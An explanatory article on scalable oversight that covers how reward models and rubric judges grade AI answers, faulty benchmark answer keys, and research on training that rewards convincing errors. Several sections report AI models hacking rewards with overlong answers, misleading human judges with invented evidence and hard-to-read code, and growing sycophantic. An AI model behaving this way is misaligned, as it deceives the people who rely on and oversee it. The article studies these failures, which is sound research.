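# Scalable oversight of AI answers that people cannot check or do not agree on

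## How a model's answers are judged, and what changes when the judge cannot tell

Scalable oversight is a family of methods for supervising an AI model that is more capable than whoever supervises it. Most of that supervision consists of marking answers. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is first trained to predict the next word on web pages, which leads it to reproduce their errors. Developers therefore train it a second time. The model writes answers, a judge (a person or another model) marks them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the well-marked ones more likely. Developers also use judges to test the finished model and decide whether it has improved.

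All this works when the judge can recognise a good answer. It works less well when the question is too hard for the judge to assess and, for different reasons, when informed people disagree about the right answer.

### From ratings to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and shifts towards whatever scored higher. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but most tasks people care about have no built-in score. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) used a human overseer instead, who compared short stretches of an agent's behaviour and said which was better. The researchers inferred a reward function from those choices, meaning a formula that would have produced the same preferences, and trained the agent on it.

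The best-known version for language models is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built at OpenAI from the earlier model GPT-3. About 40 contractors first wrote sample answers for the model to imitate. They then looked at between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt and ranked them. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and from such pairs the team trained a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. Training the reward model means making this quantity small, on average over the pairs:

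$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer the contractor preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. After training, the gap in reward between two answers estimates the log odds that a contractor would prefer the first to the second. In the last stage, the model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the algorithm adjusts the model to raise the score minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for drifting from the model it started as. No human rates the answers in this stage. The reward model's scores replace the contractors' judgments, and because the reward model was trained on those judgments, its scores also miss what the contractors tended to overlook.

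The contractors preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, the trained models made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). A patient reader can catch these errors by comparing the answer with the text, which makes them a favourable case for this kind of training.

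Even so, the judges often disagreed. Two InstructGPT contractors comparing the same pair of answers picked the same one about 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) reported that they agreed with one another on the best of four texts only about 60% of the time, although they had designed the task. They agreed with their hired labellers less often, 46% of the time on summaries and 38% on a sentiment task. Judgments also depend on the instructions given. OpenAI's contractors put helpfulness to the user first when they produced the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they assessed the final models. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers who instructed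 them.

### Known answers, and judges that are models

Some tasks can be scored without relying on anyone's preference. If the question is a sum, a program can compare the model's answer with the correct one and give a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the task is to write code, the program can run the code against tests. Developers call training on these rewards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that it depends on a verifiable ground truth. Ground truth is the correct answer, whether or not anyone knows it, while the answer key is the list of answers that a test treats as correct. The two usually match for sums, but they can differ wherever experts wrote the key, because experts make mistakes and evidence changes.

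When no program can check the answers, a model can judge them in place of the contractors. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) kept the reward-model procedure but had models from Google's PaLM 2 family choose between the answers, and the reward model learned from their choices instead of human ones. A newer practice gives the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each question, and uses the judge's overall score directly as the reward. Rubrics are attractive in medicine and the sciences, where a good answer has to get many things right. A developer can also read the criteria to see what the training rewards.

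In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model five times with the same rubrics, changing only the model that applied them. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the five results ranged from 0.296 to 0.339, compared with 0.257 before training. The choice of judge therefore mattered about as much as whether the model was trained at all. Scores also varied on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with an answer key, from 0.345 to 0.406. This suggests that the HealthBench spread did not arise only because some judges favored the same kinds of answers as the model that marks HealthBench.

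The same experiment contains an example of reward hacking, which means raising the score a judge gives without doing the task better. Model judges tend to favour long answers. After training under one of the five judges, 97% of the model's answers hit a limit of 4,000 characters, up from about 4% before training. For another judge, Liu and colleagues added a penalty for length. The share of answers hitting the limit fell from 43% to almost zero and the test score rose slightly, so the extra text had apparently pleased the judge without improving the answers.

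Rubrics can also reward false answers. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) examines questions that the supplied evidence cannot settle, where the honest answer is that nobody can say. In one case, the evidence included no trials on preventing infection and gave no probability of prevention. An answer that treats this missing evidence as a probability of zero is false, yet a rubric that gives marks for a definite figure would favour it over the honest answer, and training with that rubric would push the model towards the false one.

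Current practice mixes all of these. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes how the company engages paid workers to choose between answers, and also covers language-model graders and rewards computed by a fixed program. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek goes further by having the model in training also judge answers, with only a small set of human annotations. This saves much human labour, but a gap in the model's understanding could affect both the answer and its mark.

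### Three questions and two assumptions

Three examples will serve as test cases throughout. In the first, a model produces a long derivation in physics, and the person judging it does not know enough physics to check the steps. In the second, the model says that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks, and the judge has strong views on COVID-19. This judge could read the studies but is too attached to a prior opinion to weigh them evenly. In the third, someone asks the model whether wealth should be taxed. The judge has no agreed answer to mark against, and studying economics would not provide one.

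The mask claim comes from Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. It is a good example because even someone who correctly believes that masks help against COVID-19 may misjudge it, perhaps because it sounds like a point against masks. The ground truth is what the masks actually do to aerosols. The claim also has an answer key, because Rahman and colleagues took their claims from a collection in which experts had checked each one against journal articles.

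The wealth tax question has no such key. Parts of it are factual, such as how much money a given tax would raise. But two people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the tax is fair. This makes it a contested question, meaning one on which informed people disagree after considering the same evidence. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists ethical deliberation among the tasks that have no ground-truth answer for a mechanical check.

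Training from judgements assumes that the judge can tell right answers from wrong ones and that there is an agreed right answer. In these cases, either assumption may fail.

In the training method that Liu and colleagues used, the model writes eight answers to the same prompt and the judge marks each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each mark and divides by the spread. Answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less so. If a non-physicist gives eight derivations the same mark, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from them. If the non-physicist gives higher marks to derivations that look tidy and sound confident, the model learns to write that way, and no one can tell from the marks that the physics has not improved. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security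 Institute, concludes more generally that human approval "does not indicate correctness" on fuzzy tasks (those without clear criteria of success) where human judgement is systematically flawed.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) concludes that this kind of training is robust to erroneous rewards. That is probably less reassuring in the physics case, because random errors tend to average out over many thousands of answers, whereas a judge who accepts the same kind of mistake every time steadily pushes the model towards making it.

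The reward model builds in the assumption that people agree on an answer. Imagine that 70% of contractors prefer an answer in favour of a wealth tax and 30% prefer an equally well-written answer against it. The formula above is smallest when the reward gap equals the log odds, $\ln(0.7/0.3)\approx 0.85$, so the answer in favour scores higher. The gap is the same whether 70% of the contractors firmly hold one view or all of them lean mildly towards it. The last stage of training can then exaggerate the majority. If the model maximises reward minus $\beta$ times the drift penalty, the ideal solution multiplies the starting odds between the two answers by $e^{0.85/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, a model that began undecided would argue for the tax 70% of the time, matching the contractors' split. With $\beta=0.1$, the odds become roughly 4,800 to one, so the model would almost always argue for the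 tax. Real training may stop well short of the ideal solution, but it moves the model in that direction. Ouyang and colleagues left open how their models behave on inputs where people disagree about what the model should do.

### How "scalable oversight" got its meaning

"Scalable oversight" first referred to the problem of having too little time to check an AI system's work thoroughly. Amodei and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, imagined a robot that cleans an office. Ideally its owner would judge the work after a few hours of detailed inspection, but nobody has time for that at every step of training, so the robot has to learn from signs that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. It might then earn full marks by closing its eyes. They suggested combining rare thorough checks with frequent rough ones, which assumes that a thorough check gets the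 right answer. By 2022 the problem was that the judge might lack the skill to check the work at all. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, used the phrase for supervising "systems that potentially outperform us" on most of the skills a task requires, and proposed testing methods on non-experts whose results experts could check afterwards. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) said the problem was urgent because AI progress lets models do harder tasks, while the range of tasks that people can reliably evaluate stays the same. He proposed having AI help people evaluate. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) extends the phrase to everyday use, where someone asks a model to build software but cannot fully specify or verify the result. In all these uses after 2016, the judge cannot tell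 whether the work is good. The wealth tax is a different sort of problem. Asked about the hardest things people have to evaluate, Leike offered economic policy as an example and said he did not know whether anyone has a good system for working out which policies are good.

### Debate, consultancy and calibration

Someone in Leike's audience, who often listens to physicists talk about quantum gravity without really understanding them, said they had learned to get two of them to argue with each other. Debate is a similar method in which two models argue opposing sides of a question, or one criticises the other's answer, before a judge decides. The hope is that it is easier for an opponent to expose a false case than for a model to keep defending one.

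In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer, often assigned at random, and the judge may question the model before deciding. Researchers use consultancy mainly as a baseline for debate, because it shows how well judges decide when no opponent rebuts the argument.

Experiments of this kind usually report how often the judge is right, and many also report calibration, the match between a judge's confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated judge claims to be 80% sure, the judge is right about 80% of the time. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability the judge gave to an answer and the result, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. A judge who is 90% sure of the mask claim scores 0.01 if the answer key marks it true and 0.81 if the key marks it false, while a judge who always answers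 50% scores 0.25 either way. Nobody can calculate accuracy or a Brier score for the wealth tax, because both require an answer key.

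## Why an answer may be impossible to grade

A judge may be unable to grade an answer because they lack a skill that other people have, nobody can check the answer yet, the evidence doesn't settle the matter, the question is ambiguous, or people hold different values. Grades are unreliable in all five cases, but the remedies differ. For example, bringing in a physicist helps when the judge can't follow a physics derivation, but no expert can tell the public what it should consider fair.

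### Sorting the examples

The physics derivation is hard to check only for this judge. Someone in the right subfield could check it, given enough time. If it went beyond anything physicists have worked out, nobody could check it yet. Nobody can yet check a prediction about an experiment that hasn't been run, either. A correct answer exists, and the model may have given it, but people will find out only when someone runs the experiment.

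Unsettled evidence is a different problem, because the model has no better grounds for an answer than anyone else. The earlier case with no trials on preventing infection is an example. A judge can still mark "nobody knows" as the right answer, as long as they know how little evidence there is.

An ambiguous question has a different right answer for each reading. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, give an example from a test of research-level physics. The question asks for the lowest energy of a magnetic system and sets the strength of the interaction between neighbouring spins to 1. It does not specify whether that number multiplies the standard spin matrices or operators half their size. Physicists use both conventions, and because each interaction involves two spins, the energies differ by a factor of four.

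The question "Should wealth be taxed?" combines several of these problems. It doesn't specify the rate, the threshold or which assets count. Once someone fixes those, the revenue depends on how many rich people would move abroad or hide their assets, and the evidence may not settle that. Complete information would settle it, but people would still disagree about whether the tax is fair.

The mask claim doesn't fit neatly into any of the five cases. The obstacle is the judge's existing opinion, not a lack of skill or evidence. In practice, the claim can be grouped with the physics derivation because somebody else can supply the right answer, but teaching this judge more about aerosols may not help much.

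### Crisp, fuzzy and hard to supervise

Bowkis and colleagues classify tasks differently, partly following Leike. A crisp task has clear criteria for success. Someone can verify the result, and experts reliably agree on it. Their examples are proving a mathematical result and writing code for an experiment. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether the work is good. For example, they may disagree about what a research paper implies. Most tasks fall between the two.

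A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. Nobody can specify exactly which patterns of pixels show a bus, but almost anyone can tell whether a picture contains one. Bowkis and colleagues call a task hard to supervise only when human judgement of the output is systematically wrong.

Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the substance through which nineteenth-century physicists believed light waves travelled. An answer key from 1880 would have listed the aether as fact, and a panel of leading physicists would probably have approved it. Physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. So although agreement among experts is good evidence about the ground truth, a whole field can be wrong. Physicists corrected this error because they kept testing their ideas. Bowkis and colleagues point out that such correction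 works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test, and they expect similar trouble in AI-run research on AI safety.

Public disagreement can also mislead a judge into thinking that a question has no answer. People argued fiercely about masks during the pandemic, but a laboratory can measure how much aerosol passes through a piece of cloth.

By this classification, the physics derivation is probably crisp, even though its judge cannot grade it. For research, Bowkis and colleagues recommend fuzzy tasks that, like the derivation, are easy for an expert to supervise but hard for a non-expert. Researchers can then use the expert's verdict in place of the ground truth and measure whether an oversight method brings the non-expert closer to it.

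### What a machine-checked proof settles

In mathematics, a program can sometimes check an argument that the reader could not follow. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, the author writes both the statement and its proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms by the permitted rules. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement is true given those axioms, however long or strange the argument.

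OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) includes a construction of a non-sofic group, which answered a central open question in group theory. Willison (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model solved all ten problems for less than $2,000 each, and that Lean versions accompany the results. He adds that OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems it had tried without success. That makes the model's success rate hard to estimate, but it does not weaken a proof that Lean has verified. In November 2026 OpenAI settled how many operations the Fourier transform needs, again with a Lean proof. The Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies, and phones and medical scanners compute it constantly. Because Lean has verified the proof, someone who cannot follow the argument can still rely on the result.

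People must still judge whether the formal statement matches what they had in mind. The Fourier theorem is about the number of operations in a linear circuit, an idealised machine that only adds numbers and multiplies them by constants. A reader could mistake it for a theorem about how fast a phone can process sound, and Lean would not detect that mistake.

Smaller slips can also change the meaning of a statement. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and in its standard mathematical library 1 divided by 0 is 0. An author who forgets this can write a provable statement that doesn't mean what they intended. A theorem about all objects with certain properties is trivially true if no object has all of those properties. For the non-sofic group, someone who knows group theory has to read the Lean definition of "sofic" and confirm that it matches the one mathematicians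 use.

Sometimes that reading is short. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists the theorem that the Ramsey number $R_k(3)$ grows as $k^{\Theta(k)}$, or roughly as $k$ to the power of some multiple of $k$. $R_k(3)$ is the smallest number of points for which joining every pair with a line in one of $k$ colours always produces a triangle of a single colour. A mathematician could check a formal version of that definition in minutes, and nobody has to judge the proof, which may be far harder.

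A machine-checked proof can therefore make it possible to check an answer that nobody could check before, without making any judge more skilled. It would help less with the physics derivation. Lean could check the algebra, but physics also involves building a model and, as Ansari and colleagues observe, choosing appropriate assumptions. Someone has to know the physical system well enough to judge whether those assumptions fit.

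### Auditing the answer key

Most questions have no formal proof, so developers rely on answer keys that experts write. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) describes one of the best-known tests of this kind, which has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. Nearly 1,000 people contributed questions, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. To avoid ambiguity and disputes over values, the organisers told reviewers to look for questions with a single, objectively correct answer and to reject anything about morality. They also accepted only questions that the leading models of the time got wrong. Reviewers with graduate degrees then read the remaining questions, but they did not have to verify a contributor's full solution if doing so would take more than five minutes.

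Selecting questions that models fail also favours questions with wrong answer keys. If a contributor's answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, and the question gets through. The organisers logged over 70,000 submission attempts, which yielded about 13,000 questions that stumped the models. Suppose each attempt was a separate question, 5% had wrong answers, and no model ever matched a wrong answer. All 3,500 faulty questions would then get through and make up 27% of the 13,000. The 5% is only illustrative, but even careful contributors could easily end up producing a key with many errors. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) also links the exam's error rate to how the organisers selected questions.

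Ríos was reporting on an audit by FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for science. In 2025 it examined the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions, using some independent experts and its own AI agent, which searched the literature. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the share of wrong answers at about 29%.

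A published paper can contradict a correct answer, and the exam's organisers made a similar point in reply. They had several experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and let the question writers respond to objections. The experts disagreed with the answer key on about 18% of the questions. Counting every question on which even one expert disagreed would have raised the figure to 25%. In several cases, one reviewer had found something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer. Other questions drew on contributors' own experiments, which a literature search may not find. The organisers estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public exam, based on a sample of 200 questions that they checked after an earlier round of corrections.

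Letting authors respond probably removes some false alarms, but it also gives a say to someone with a stake in the answer. If an answer depends on an experiment that only its author has seen, it may well be true, but nobody else can check it yet.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists, most with master's degrees or doctorates, assessed each question and its answer. AI models attempted each question eight times, and Alibaba's own experts made the final decisions. They kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed the other 689 as uncertain.

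Not all 1,143 had wrong answers, because the team also corrected notation and faulty explanations. The change in models' scores gives a better idea of how many errors affected the marking. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 33.4% to 43.3% on the whole text-only exam, and from 14.4% to 52.5% on the part where the team had changed the question or the answer. If nothing else changed, the first gain should equal the second multiplied by that part's share of the questions. This puts the share at $9.95/38.04\approx 0.26$, or about a quarter. The other models' scores give values between 0.24 and 0.29.

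AI models also proposed some of the repairs, which may have biased the new answer key in their favour. Zhai and colleagues treated these proposals as supporting evidence and left the decisions to people, but an expert who sees a plausible answer from a model may be inclined to adopt it.

At least one correction to the answer key looks more like a choice between two readings of the question. In speculative decoding, one model drafts text and a second model accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the second model would accept the draft if both were the same model. The original answer was below 100%, because the hardware computes slightly different numbers in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, the mathematical answer. An engineer could defend the original answer as a description of real hardware, so the question was arguably ambiguous.

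Some of the 689 uncertain questions need unusual assumptions, some divide the experts, and others need a source or a specialist that the team did not have. Among the questions that failed the first check, the reviewers judged 37% of the mathematics answers definitely wrong but left most answers in the humanities and social sciences undecided. Part of that difference arose because the team attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science.

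### Re-grading a model's failures

Ansari and colleagues, mostly at Yale, started from a model's apparent failures instead. In work from September 2026, they gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol up to five attempts at each of the exam's 202 text-only physics questions. The grader rejected every attempt on 98 of them. Reviewers traced 86 of these failures to a faulty question or answer key, 4 to the grader marking a correct answer wrong, and 8 to the model's own mistakes.

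Non-specialists can spot some of the faults. One question asks for the ratio of two quantities of the form $1-\cos\theta$. This ratio can never be negative, but the official answer was $-\sqrt{2}$. The question's author had set up the algebra correctly but made an arithmetic error at the end. The model had given the correct answer, $2-\sqrt{2}$.

Physics PhD students re-graded the cases in their own areas of expertise. They saw the question, the official solution, the model's answer and a preliminary AI review, which may have influenced them. Two students reviewed 84 of the 98 cases and disagreed on 24, and a third review settled each dispute. In 11 of the 24, both students cleared the model but disagreed about whether the question or the grader was at fault. In the other 13, one student blamed the question and the other blamed the model. Even if reviewers had decided all 13 against the model,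 it would have been at fault in at most 21 of the 98 cases, so the main finding holds. But even trained physicists often disagreed about why a short, supposedly objective answer had failed.

After the team dropped the 86 faulty questions, the model's average score over four attempts rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Dropping questions that a model failed raises its score whether or not they are faulty. If the model had scored zero on those 86, removing them would have raised its average to about 82%. The new score is therefore only as reliable as the 86 verdicts. The students also never examined the 104 questions on which the grader had accepted an answer. Some of those may be faulty too, and in a few the model's wrong answer may have matched a wrong key.

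The same project avoided this problem on CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions in condensed matter theory. A specialist reviewed every question, whatever the model had answered, after first outlining an approach without seeing the official solution. The specialists found defects in 30 questions and repaired 29 of them, and the model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. On CritPt, a set of research-level problems whose official solutions are not public, specialists worked out their own answers to 56 problems. Against these answers, the model scored 82.6% on the unchanged questions, compared with a published 32.3% on the full set of 70. Anthropic had separately asked experts to correct CritPt, and Ansari and colleagues note that Anthropic's model Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on that version.

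They also re-examined rejected answers from three tests with more conventional physics problems, where the grader was often to blame:

| Test | Rejected answers | Faulty question or key | Faulty grader | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (physics) | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |

Even when a question has a definite answer and the answer key is right, a simple program may mark a correct answer wrong. PHYBench and PRISM-Physics use fixed rules to compare a model's answer with the key. On one PHYBench question about the tension in a rope, the model answered $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ and the key had $\sqrt{6}P/18$. These are equal, but the program gave no credit.

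### The arithmetic of a faulty key

Let $e$ be the share of questions with a wrong key and $p$ the probability that a model answers a question correctly. Let $q$ be the probability that, on a question with a wrong key, the model happens to give the same wrong answer. Its expected score is

$$(1-e)\,p+e\,q$$

With $e=0.3$ and $p=0.95$, the first term is 66.5%. The model is wrong only 5% of the time, so $q$ cannot exceed 0.05 and the second term adds at most 1.5 percentage points. A model that is right 95% of the time scores about 67%, and a perfect one scores 70%. A model's expected score can exceed 70% only if it repeats some of the key's errors. A model that had learned the whole key, errors included, would score 100% but be right on only 70% of the questions.

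A faulty answer key can also put models in the wrong order. Suppose the key is wrong on 30% of the questions, and a weaker model that is normally right 80% of the time has learned half of the key's errors. The weaker model scores $0.7\times 0.8+0.3\times 0.5=71\%$, ahead of the model that is right 95% of the time, even though only about 68% of the weaker model's answers are correct.

Far smaller error rates have changed real rankings. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) studied a version of GSM8K, a popular set of school-level mathematics problems, in which earlier reviewers had judged 88 of 997 questions invalid. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before the corrections and second from the top after them. When most models answer nearly every question correctly, a few dozen bad questions can determine their ranking.

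Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found a model that may have learned an answer key's errors. They collected answers from 114 models to nearly 21,000 questions from seven tests. Stronger models ordinarily match the key more often than weaker ones, but they tend to match it less often when the key is wrong. For each question, Land and Bikel fitted one curve that assumes an ideally capable model would always match the key and another that assumes it never would, and they flagged the question if the second fitted better.

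One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, matched the answer key on 78% of the suspected errors, compared with 38% for similar models. Its large training set may have included the test questions or close variants, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the test. Its answers alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart. Land and Bikel also found that errors spread when developers build new tests from old ones. For example, mistakes in GSM8K reappeared in later tests whose developers had assumed the old key was correct.

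Of the 200 questions that Land and Bikel's method ranked most suspicious, 95% had a wrong answer key. But they used GPT-5.4 to decide which keys were wrong, so that figure partly measures agreement between models. If strong models share a misconception, they will all disagree with a correct key, and the method will flag it. Land and Bikel also assumed that every answer in GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, was correct, because checking those answers requires expertise in each field. The method is therefore largely unproven on the questions where judges most need it. Truong and colleagues use related statistics on nine tests, but only to choose which questions experts should look at first. On the test where this worked best, the experts confirmed a fault in 84% of the flagged questions.

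A wrong answer key does the most harm in training when its mistake is plausible. If one of the model's answers makes the same mistake, only that answer is rewarded, and the model becomes more likely to make the mistake again. When none of the model's answers match the key, the model learns nothing from the question.

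## How training on human judgement rewards convincing errors

A human judge can do more damage than a faulty answer key. The key rewards only the mistakes it contains, but a model can learn to present its own mistakes in ways a human judge will accept. The argument that training encourages this has three premises: judges accept some wrong answers, training makes a model produce more of whatever judges accept, and making a wrong answer convincing is sometimes easier than correcting it. If all three hold, training removes the errors that judges notice but leaves the ones they miss, and may add more of them.

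### The argument in numbers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. The judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, or 63 right answers and 9 wrong ones, so 87.5% of the accepted answers are right. Now suppose that training only makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that the judge accepts 80% of them. The judge now accepts 24 wrong answers along with the same 63 right ones. The share of all answers that the judge accepts has risen from 72% to 87%, but the share of accepted answers that are right has fallen from 87.5% to about 72%.

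A real gain in accuracy could have produced the same 87% approval rate. If the judge still accepted only 30% of wrong answers, the model would have to get 95% of questions right to reach that rate. A developer who sees only the approval rate can't tell whether the model is right 95% of the time or 70%.

The incentive to be right also weakens as wrong answers become more convincing. At the start, correcting a wrong answer raises its chance of acceptance from 30% to 90%. Once the wrong answer is convincing, correcting it raises that chance only from 80% to 90%.

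Errors can also become harder to find without any persuasion. Suppose training corrects the 21 wrong answers that the judge rejected. The model now gets 91 questions right, but the judge accepts all nine remaining errors. So if the judge accepts a larger share of a model's wrong answers, that doesn't prove the model has become more persuasive, because it may just have stopped making the obvious mistakes.

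### The first test on people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the first direct human test of this argument. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of training behind InstructGPT. The researchers used models with about seven billion parameters and two tasks whose correct answers they already knew.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage, typically around 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

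As with InstructGPT, training used automatic rewards in place of human judgements. One reward model for the reading task imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments. Another learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. In the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that judges mostly relied on a few simple tests. This reward correlated more strongly with the judges' verdicts (0.59) than actual correctness did (0.49).

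Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved of their answers more often and made more mistakes in judging them:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

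An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers is worse than chance, although Wen and colleagues counted "not sure" as rejecting the model's answer. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, which largely rules out the explanation that the model had merely corrected its obvious errors and left the subtle ones.

The judges tried as hard with the trained models as with the earlier ones. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained reading model invented more believable evidence and was less likely to switch from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so judges relied more on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test the judge wrote but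 only 27% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem, also wrong, had passed 58%.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward based only on whether the answer was really correct. Accuracy rose, and wrong answers misled people far less often than after training on the flawed rewards. This suggests the flawed rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

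### Can better judging solve the problem?

The premise that judges accept some wrong answers is well supported. Wen's judges accepted 30% to 47% of them even before this training. Asking the model to explain itself may make matters worse. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) defines false trust as the share of wrong answers among those people judge correct. In the example above, false trust rises from 12.5% to about 28%. In the paper's experiment, people judged more answers correct when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation. False trust was lowest when the explanation gave points both for and against the answer.

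That last result also supports the best objection to this premise, which is that developers can choose how carefully people judge. Three minutes is very little time for a long passage. Developers could give judges more time, better tools and opposing arguments, and exclude from training any questions that people still judge poorly.

Extra time would probably help a lot when the judge is merely rushed, but less with the physics derivation, because it does not teach the judge physics. Fewer mistakes may not be enough if the judge keeps accepting the same kind of error.

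### Does training amplify whatever judges accept?

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia worked out when training makes a trait more common. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. As in the wealth tax example, the ideal solution multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. If a share $p$ of the model's answers has some trait before training, the share changes by

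$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over answers with the trait, $m_0$ is the average over answers without it, and $Z$ is the average over all answers. The trait becomes more common exactly when $m_1 > m_0$, so training also suppresses errors that judges reliably mark down.

The starting share of answers that agree with a user's mistake also matters. Suppose these answers score one point more than answers that correct the mistake. With $\beta=1$, training raises their share from 50% to 73%, but from 1% to only 2.7%. With $\beta=0.1$, it raises even a 1% share to more than 99%.

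Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers then generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others.

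*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern for misleading language. After preference training, more than 80% of answers received the top rating, but the model also more often used empty rhetoric, unverified claims and true statements that leave a false impression.

The strongest evidence against blaming preference training for sycophancy comes from *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), which measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models, using three tests. After the models had learned to imitate sample answers, but before any preference training, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

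This makes it doubtful that preference training is the main source of sycophancy, at least in these models. Human judgement may still play a part, because people also choose the sample answers, and developers often take these from chatbots that have already had preference training. Yang and colleagues also measured how readily models give in to users or flatter them, which is different from how hard their mistakes are to spot. A model could become less sycophantic and still get better at inventing plausible quotations.

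### When is a convincing error easier than the truth?

The premise that convincing errors can be easier to produce than correct answers has the weakest support, partly because of problems with Wen's reading experiment. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reward model was never given the passage. It received only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check it against the passage. The model being trained received only the start of the passage, which GPT-4o estimated was too little to determine the answer in 86–88% of cases.

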